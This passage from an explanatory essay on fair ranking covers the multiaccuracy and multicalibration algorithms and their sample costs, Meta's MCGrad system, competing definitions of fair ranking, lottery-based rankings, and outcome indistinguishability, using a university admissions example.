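For the two groups above, the loop needs only one shift. Everyone starts at 0.5, which is right for S′ but 0.3 too low for S. Raising S to 0.8 removes the entire mean squared error of 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, and sorting by score then puts S first. If the loop instead started with S at 0.8 and the two halves of S′ at 1 and 0, the multiaccuracy version would stop immediately because both group averages are right, while the multicalibration version would move both halves of S′ to 0.5 and produce the correct ranking.

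The university can start from a predictor it already has. If the rates are exact, the corrections can only lower the predictor's mean squared error, so this kind of fairness does not reduce accuracy.

### How much data and computation it takes

For multiaccuracy, the groups to check are known in advance, so one sample can serve for all of them. Dwork and colleagues give a bound, up to logarithmic factors, of

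log(|C|/δ) / (γα²)

labelled samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

In multicalibration, the pieces depend on the current scores, which depend on the outcomes already used. If the loop kept consulting the same outcomes, it might correct scores to fit accidents of the sample. Drawing a new sample for every shift would avoid this at a high price. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the loop submit its current average for a piece. If the average is about right, it receives only a confirmation, and otherwise it receives a slightly noisy estimate of the true rate. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect an answer, and it also limits how closely the loop can fit the sample. The resulting bound is

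log(|C|/δ) / (γ^(3/2) α^(11/2)).

With γ = α = 0.05, the denominators alone give 8,000 samples for multiaccuracy and about 1.3 billion for multicalibration. The number of groups matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm. The 3.7 million four-attribute groups in the earlier example contribute a factor of about 15.

The running time depends mainly on the number of groups, |C|. It is polynomial in |C| and the sample size, because the loop may have to check every group to find one that needs correcting. If the groups have a convenient structure, a learning algorithm can find a correction without listing them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that this is not possible in general, because under standard cryptographic assumptions the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of |C|.

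*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow polynomially with 1/ε. Here ε is the limit on each group's average calibration error over all scores, weighted by the group's share of the population. By the same measure, the 2017 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ samples, and calibration on the population alone needs 1/ε². Because of the weighting, an average error of 0.05 within a group that makes up 5 percent of the population requires ε = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At that ε, the 1/ε³ bound is about 64 million samples before logarithmic factors.

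The algorithm that achieves 1/ε³ draws each person's score at random from a distribution, so sorting by those scores would give a random ranking. But Dwork and colleagues assume a fixed score for each person. Among the earlier algorithms that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* compares, those with fixed scores need 1/ε⁷ samples or more, far above the lower bound.

Auditing can also be hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies collections too large to list, which an algorithm can search only through a learning procedure. For such collections, estimating how far a given predictor is from multicalibration can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated one, so an outside auditor may have a harder task than the university.

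### Multicalibration in practice

Companies made little use of multicalibration until Meta deployed a system called MCGrad. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that it runs on hundreds of the company's models and produces more than a million predictions per second. Users name the features that matter, such as age and country, but do not have to list groups. MCGrad then fits a series of small decision trees to the remaining errors, using the current score as an additional feature. A branch of a tree can therefore pick out people with certain features and a certain range of scores, much like a piece in the learning loop. MCGrad repeats the process with the updated scores until the error on held-out data begins to rise.

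Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with several other methods on 11 public datasets, using a large set of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56.1 percent on average and did best on 10 of the datasets. An implementation of the 2017 algorithm reduced the error by only 1.4 percent, but it had been given fewer than 15 groups. On those groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54 percent and the older algorithm by 36 percent. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction and the older algorithm about 5,000.

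The production results bear more directly on rankings. In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Platt scaling applies the same increasing function to every score, so it leaves the order of people unchanged. MCGrad can move one group past another, and it improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, on 24 of the 27 models. But that measure covers the whole population, so it does not show how any particular group fared.

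MCGrad also does not guarantee a chosen slack for every group. Its theoretical bound on the error depends on how much the scores are still changing between rounds, and MCGrad may stop before they settle. The benchmark measure also gives small groups less weight. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's error by the random variation expected in a group of that size, because otherwise the measure is mostly noise. An error in a group of 100 people therefore counts about a tenth as much as an equal error in a group of 10,000.

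*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* also focuses mainly on small groups. It argues that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, and that implementations seldom handle more than two or three. MCGrad largely solves the problem of listing groups, but not the problem of small samples. In a standard US census dataset, 37 percent of non-white people belong to sets of at most 25 people with identical recorded values, compared with 9 percent of white people. A success rate estimated from 25 people can have a standard error of 10 percentage points. By default, MCGrad's trees never split off a set of fewer than 160 training examples, so a set of 25 cannot receive its own correction.

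## The paper's place in fair-ranking research and in its authors' work

*Learning from Outcomes* tests rankings against outcome data. Much other research on fair ranking starts from how many members of each group rank near the top, or from how much a high rank benefits the person who holds it.

### Three aims of a fair ranking

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, sort existing definitions of fair ranking roughly into three kinds. Composition-based definitions limit how far the groups' shares may differ near the top of the list. Opportunity-based definitions distribute the benefits of a position, such as attention or clicks, according to merit instead of giving nearly all of them to the top-ranked candidate. Evidence-based definitions require the order to agree with what the data show about merit, and Singh and colleagues place the 2019 paper in this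 group.

The aims lead to different decisions about the university's 20,000 applicants. Suppose again that half of them, group S, each have a true probability of 0.8 and the other half, S′, each have 0.5. If the university has 1,000 places and divides them equally, it admits 500 from each group and can expect 650 graduates. If it divides them in proportion to merit, it admits about 615 from S and can expect about 685 graduates. If it follows the evidence, it gives all 1,000 places to S and can expect 800 graduates.

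Proportional sharing is closer to the evidence-based aim than it appears from these numbers. Suppose S keeps its 8/13 share at every cut-off until all its members have a place. The top 16,250 places then contain all of S and 62.5 percent of S′. Scoring these 16,250 people 0.8 and everyone else 0 gives both groups their true averages, so the ranking is evidence-consistent with zero slack. The ranking still fails the reflexive tests at small slack, because many members of S′ rank ahead of members of S who are more likely to graduate.

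If members of S′ graduate less often because the university treats them badly, an evidence-based ranking carries that disadvantage forward. Someone who thinks this is the case has a reason to prefer equal shares.

### Tests that the true order can fail

Some researchers treat a ranking as a set of pairwise comparisons and require equal error rates across groups. One such error rate is the cross-AUC, or xAUC, of Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou. Dwork and colleagues describe it as the probability that a random success from one group ranks below a random failure from the other. They consider it similar to domination but significantly weaker. The xAUC averages over all such pairs to give one number, whereas domination compares the two groups at every cut-off.

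Requiring equal cross-group error rates can also rule out the correct order. Ranking the 20,000 applicants by p* puts all of S ahead of all of S′. Every success in S′ then ranks below every failure in S, so one error rate is 100 percent and the other is 0. To equalise them, the university would have to rank some members of S′ above stronger applicants.

The ranking induced by p* always passes the 2019 paper's tests, because p* is a consistent predictor with the right averages. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues use this property to distinguish evidence-based fairness from other approaches. "Nature", their name for whatever process produces the outcomes, always passes evidence-based tests, but it may lack the properties that parity requirements are designed to check for.

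### The argument for a lottery

Singh and colleagues object to any fixed order when merit is uncertain. A job applicant with a 3.8 grade average may well be a better worker than one with a 3.9, yet sorting by grades always puts the applicant with the 3.9 ahead. Under their axiom, if there is a 60 percent chance that A's merit equals or exceeds B's, then A must fare no worse than B at least 60 percent of the time, and the same rule applies to any other probability. They don't prove the axiom, because it is meant to express a basic sense of fairness.

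To apply the axiom to a whole list, they start from a probability distribution over everyone's merits, given the evidence. A randomised ranking is φ-fair, for φ between 0 and 1, if for every person x and every position k,

Pr[x is placed in the top k] ≥ φ · Pr[x is among the top k in merit].

At φ = 0 there is no constraint. Full fairness, φ = 1, is easy to achieve by drawing one set of merits from the distribution and sorting people by it. A person's chance of each place is the same in every fully fair lottery, because for any k, both sides of the inequality add up to k over everyone, so no one can have more than the required chance without someone else having less.

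With yes-or-no outcomes, one can take a person's merit to be the outcome itself. The lottery then tosses a coin for each applicant, biased by that applicant's probability of success, and places the simulated successes first, with ties broken at random. An applicant with probability p lands ahead of one with probability q with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2.

Applicants at 0.51 and 0.49 therefore have almost equal chances of coming first. An applicant at 0.9 comes ahead of one at 0.3 only 80 percent of the time. If these two compete for one place, the winner has a 0.78 chance of graduating, compared with 0.9 under a fixed order.

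If merit meant p* instead, and the university knew p*, no uncertainty would remain and the fixed order would be fully fair. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether luck in a person's future counts as uncertainty about their merit, as Singh and colleagues say it does.

Singh and colleagues' lottery can make an employer pick a much worse candidate. In one of their examples, an employer knows that one majority candidate has merit 1. Among n minority candidates, one has merit slightly above 1 and the others have none, but the employer cannot tell which one. A fully fair employer must pick one of the n at random, and with n = 100 will pick someone with no merit 99 times in 100. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the employer a strong reason to learn more about the minority candidates. With an evidence-consistent ranking, uninformative files instead disadvantage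 the candidates themselves, as they do the poor school's students in the earlier example of the wealthy and the poor school.

### The test at KDD 2020

Singh and colleagues tested their lottery at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. They built a system that recommended conference papers to participants, and they randomly assigned its users to two groups. The control group saw papers sorted by an estimated relevance score. For the other group, the system added random noise to each score before sorting, with more noise for papers that scored poorly for everyone. Reviewers had accepted those papers, so they were presumably relevant to somebody, but the system couldn't identify to whom.

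Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system, 213 in the control condition and 248 in the lottery condition. The researchers counted a paper as exposed whenever a user scrolled to the page of five recommendations containing it. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.330 to 0.300.

Users in both conditions viewed about 10.8 pages, and none of the differences in engagement was statistically significant. But the sample was too small to show that the lottery left users no worse off. Those who received randomised lists read 28 percent fewer abstracts on average and added 41 percent fewer papers to their calendars, though they made nearly twice as many bookmarks.

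Recommending papers is also an easier case for randomisation than admitting students, because a paper that isn't recommended to one user gets another chance with the next, while an applicant usually gets one decision. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a coin toss between two equal candidates is fair before the toss but not after it, and that outsiders can hardly check whether a single decision was random. They reply that choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is essentially random too, though the rule is easier to defend.

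### Stability and its price

Devic and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule cannot be stable unless it ignores the predictions, which leads them to the same lottery. They call their version the "uncertainty aware" ranking, and it works with any ordered set of outcomes, such as dropping out, still being enrolled and graduating. It draws an outcome for each person from the predicted probabilities, sorts people by outcome and breaks ties at random. They also prove that when the predictions change, a person's chance of holding any given place changes by at most the total change in everyone's predictions.

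They tested this on the pairs of neural networks whose sorted lists often disagreed. Between the two networks in a pair, the largest change in anyone's chance of any place averaged 0.011 on the census data and 0.012 on the student data, while the predictions changed by totals of 0.97 and 0.65 respectively. The small changes in chance are slightly less impressive than they look, because the lottery spreads each person over thirty places and the average chance of any one place is only 0.033.

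The lottery also gave up much of the value of sorting. Devic and colleagues measured usefulness, as judged by the network's own predictions, on a scale where the sorted order scores 1 and its reverse scores 0. For lists of twenty people, the results were:

| | Census data | Student data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted order | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty aware lottery | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Uniformly random order | 0.54 | 0.55 |

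The lottery thus kept about 40 percent of the gain over a random order in the census data and 67 percent in the student data. Singh and colleagues had found a loss of under one percentage point in a simulation with film ratings. But their scale did not set the worst order to 0, and films rated from 1 to 5 score well above 0 in any order. Using the lottery only some of the time and sorting otherwise reduces the loss but weakens the stability guarantee in proportion.

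Devic and colleagues' main theorem assumes that n people are drawn at random from the population. If the predictor is multiaccurate, the lottery gives each group in C nearly the same chance of every position as a lottery based on the true probabilities would. If the predictor is multicalibrated, this also holds for members of a group who have similar predictions. The 2019 paper has no guarantee for individual positions.

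The theorem's bound is loose, however. It limits the error in the probability that a person chosen at random from the n people belongs to the group and holds the position. With L possible outcomes and a slack of α, the limit is Lnα. That probability cannot exceed 1/n, so the bound is informative only if α is below 1/(Ln²), which is 1/1,800 for thirty people and two outcomes.

### How far ties answer the objection

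The 2019 paper contains two partial replies. It allows ties, so a ranking need not separate people who are indistinguishable in the data, and a university that needs a strict order can break ties at random. Devic and colleagues consider only strict orders. Without ties, a deterministic rule must arbitrarily put one of two people with identical predictions first.

The other reply is that swaps between nearly equal people are not errors under adjacency. If retraining changes a predictor by δ on average, the guaranteed bound on its ranking's error rises by at most δ, no matter how many people change places.

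This answers the objection as far as accuracy goes, but it doesn't help the applicant who loses a place. Ties don't make a deterministic rule stable either. A finite set of people has only finitely many orders, with or without ties, so a rule whose ranking depends on the predictions must at some point jump from one order to another. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 0.7 and holds a lottery for the next band, giving each person in it a 25 percent chance. If retraining moves an applicant's score from 0.699 to 0.701, their chance of admission jumps from 25 to 100 percent.

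The same thing can happen to a whole group. Devic and colleagues consider two types of people who all have a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor that gives one type 1/2 + α and the other 1/2 − α. Sorting puts the first type ahead of the second even if α is tiny. If the types are equally common and the university has room for half the applicants, it admits only the first type. Under the lottery, a member of the first type beats a member of the second with probability 1/2 + α, which is close to even when α is small.

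The sorted ranking nevertheless passes all the 2019 tests with zero slack, because a constant score of 1/2 is consistent with it and correct for every group. The tests allow a preference that the evidence doesn't support, as long as the evidence doesn't contradict it. Tying everyone would also pass, but the tests don't require it. The paper's suggested check on the evidence would at least reveal the problem, because the share of the first type who rank in the top tenth can be anything from 0 to 20 percent among evidence-consistent rankings.

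### From individual fairness to evidence

The idea that similar people should have similar chances goes back to 2012, when two of the 2019 authors, Dwork and Reingold, proposed individual fairness with Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel. Individual fairness requires a measure of distance between people for the task at hand, and the difference between two people's predictions may be at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Devic and colleagues prove that a stable lottery preserves this property if it treats people symmetrically, so two similar applicants have similar chances of getting each place in the ranking.

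As Dwork and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, individual fairness needs a distance between every pair of people, and there may be no one who can supply these distances. Comparing a few demographic groups is easier, but it protects individuals only weakly, and some of the usual group requirements are incompatible with one another.

In 2018, several of the authors proposed fairness definitions between group and individual fairness. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum required similar treatment on average across many groups, which takes far fewer distances between individuals. Rothblum and Yona allowed exceptions for a small fraction of pairs. Multicalibration, from the same year, needs no distances because it compares predictions with outcomes.

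*Learning from Outcomes* applied that approach to rankings. Its authors trace their interest in rankings to the 2012 paper's proposal for fair affirmative action. They liken the proposal to admissions in Texas and California, where universities rank students by grades within each high school and admit the top students from each.

### Outcome indistinguishability

The same five authors then returned to what it means for one person's predicted probability to be right. A 70 percent prediction is commonly taken to mean that 70 percent of people of that person's type succeed. This works if the data sort people into a few types. But if the data describe everyone uniquely, each type has one member and one outcome, so its success rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

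In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues compare the outcomes that a predictor would generate with the real ones. Pick a random person and attach either that person's real outcome or a simulated one, from a coin toss with the predicted probability. An auditing algorithm A, called a distinguisher, examines the pair and answers 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, with error ε, if for every A in a chosen class,

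|Pr[A answers 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A answers 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

The definition has four levels, which differ in what the distinguisher may use:

1. **No access:** only the person's data and the outcome.
2. **Sample access:** also the prediction for that person.
3. **Oracle access:** also predictions for any other people it chooses to ask about.
4. **Code access:** the full program that makes the predictions.

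The two lower levels correspond to the two kinds of predictor behind the 2019 tests. For a group S, let A answer 1 when the person belongs to S and the outcome is a success. The gap between its two probabilities is then

(share of the population in S) × |p*(S) − p(S)|.

If S is a tenth of the population and the gap is at most 0.005, the predictor's average on S is within 0.05 of the true average. Indistinguishability at the no-access level therefore gives multiaccuracy, and the predictor is a certificate that its ranking is evidence-consistent. Multiaccuracy also gives indistinguishability if the collection of groups includes, for each distinguisher, the people for whom it outputs 1 given a success and the people for whom it outputs 1 given a failure. If the predictor's averages are accurate on both groups, the distinguisher's gap is small.

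With sample access, A can also check the score and output 1 only for successful members of S with score v. This tests whether members of S with that score succeed at the predicted rate, as multicalibration requires. If a predictor is multicalibrated, its ranking passes the reflexive test.

Oracle and code access, which have no counterpart in the 2019 paper, are much harder to satisfy than the two lower levels. For those lower levels, the predictor's size needs to grow only in proportion to the distinguishers' size and to 1/ε². For oracle access, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct can grow exponentially in 1/ε². They prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting large cliques (sets of mutually connected points in a network) is as hard as computer scientists believe.

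Their proof uses a population whose outcomes encode a series of increasingly hard problems. A distinguisher can check the predictor's answer to one problem with little computation by querying the predictor on the next easier one. To pass every check, the predictor must solve even the hardest problem, although no distinguisher could solve it alone in the time it has. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the algorithm, because past predictions alone support much weaker tests.

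### What one person's probability can mean

"Learning from Outcomes" (2019) had already suggested that any multicalibrated predictor is a legitimate candidate for p*. The argument starts from a population in which each person is certain to succeed or certain to fail, but no efficient algorithm can tell which. Assigning everyone a probability of 1/2 is then a legitimate description. If the data also reveal the averages of many groups, a predictor has to be consistent with them, but the choices they leave open are legitimate in the same way. Outcome indistinguishability makes this precise by specifying who is trying to refute the predictor and what they may examine.

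A predictor that nobody can refute may still be very inaccurate. In that population, the constant score of 1/2 has an average error of 1/2. It gives everyone the same rank, so a university that then admits by lottery gives about half its places to people who are certain to fail. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that their constructions can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect.

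They also consider a stricter definition, in which the distinguisher sees real outcomes paired with either the true probabilities, p*, or the predicted ones. For some very simple distinguishers, a predictor can meet this definition only if it is statistically close to p*, which outcome data cannot guarantee.

Better data can reveal errors that were previously undetectable. If the poor school introduced an informative exam, for example, a distinguisher could use the results to tell its strong students from its weak ones and refute a predictor that scored them all 0.6. Dwork and colleagues show that the learning loop can resume from the old predictor when such information arrives, and that only a limited number of substantial corrections can follow.

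*From the Real Towards the Ideal* (Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum, 2023) shows when the choice between candidates for p* matters. Its goal is a predictor that is indistinguishable from corrected probabilities, for which no outcomes exist. Under some correction rules, such as adding 0.2 to everyone's probability, two candidates that fit the real outcomes equally well lead to different corrected averages.
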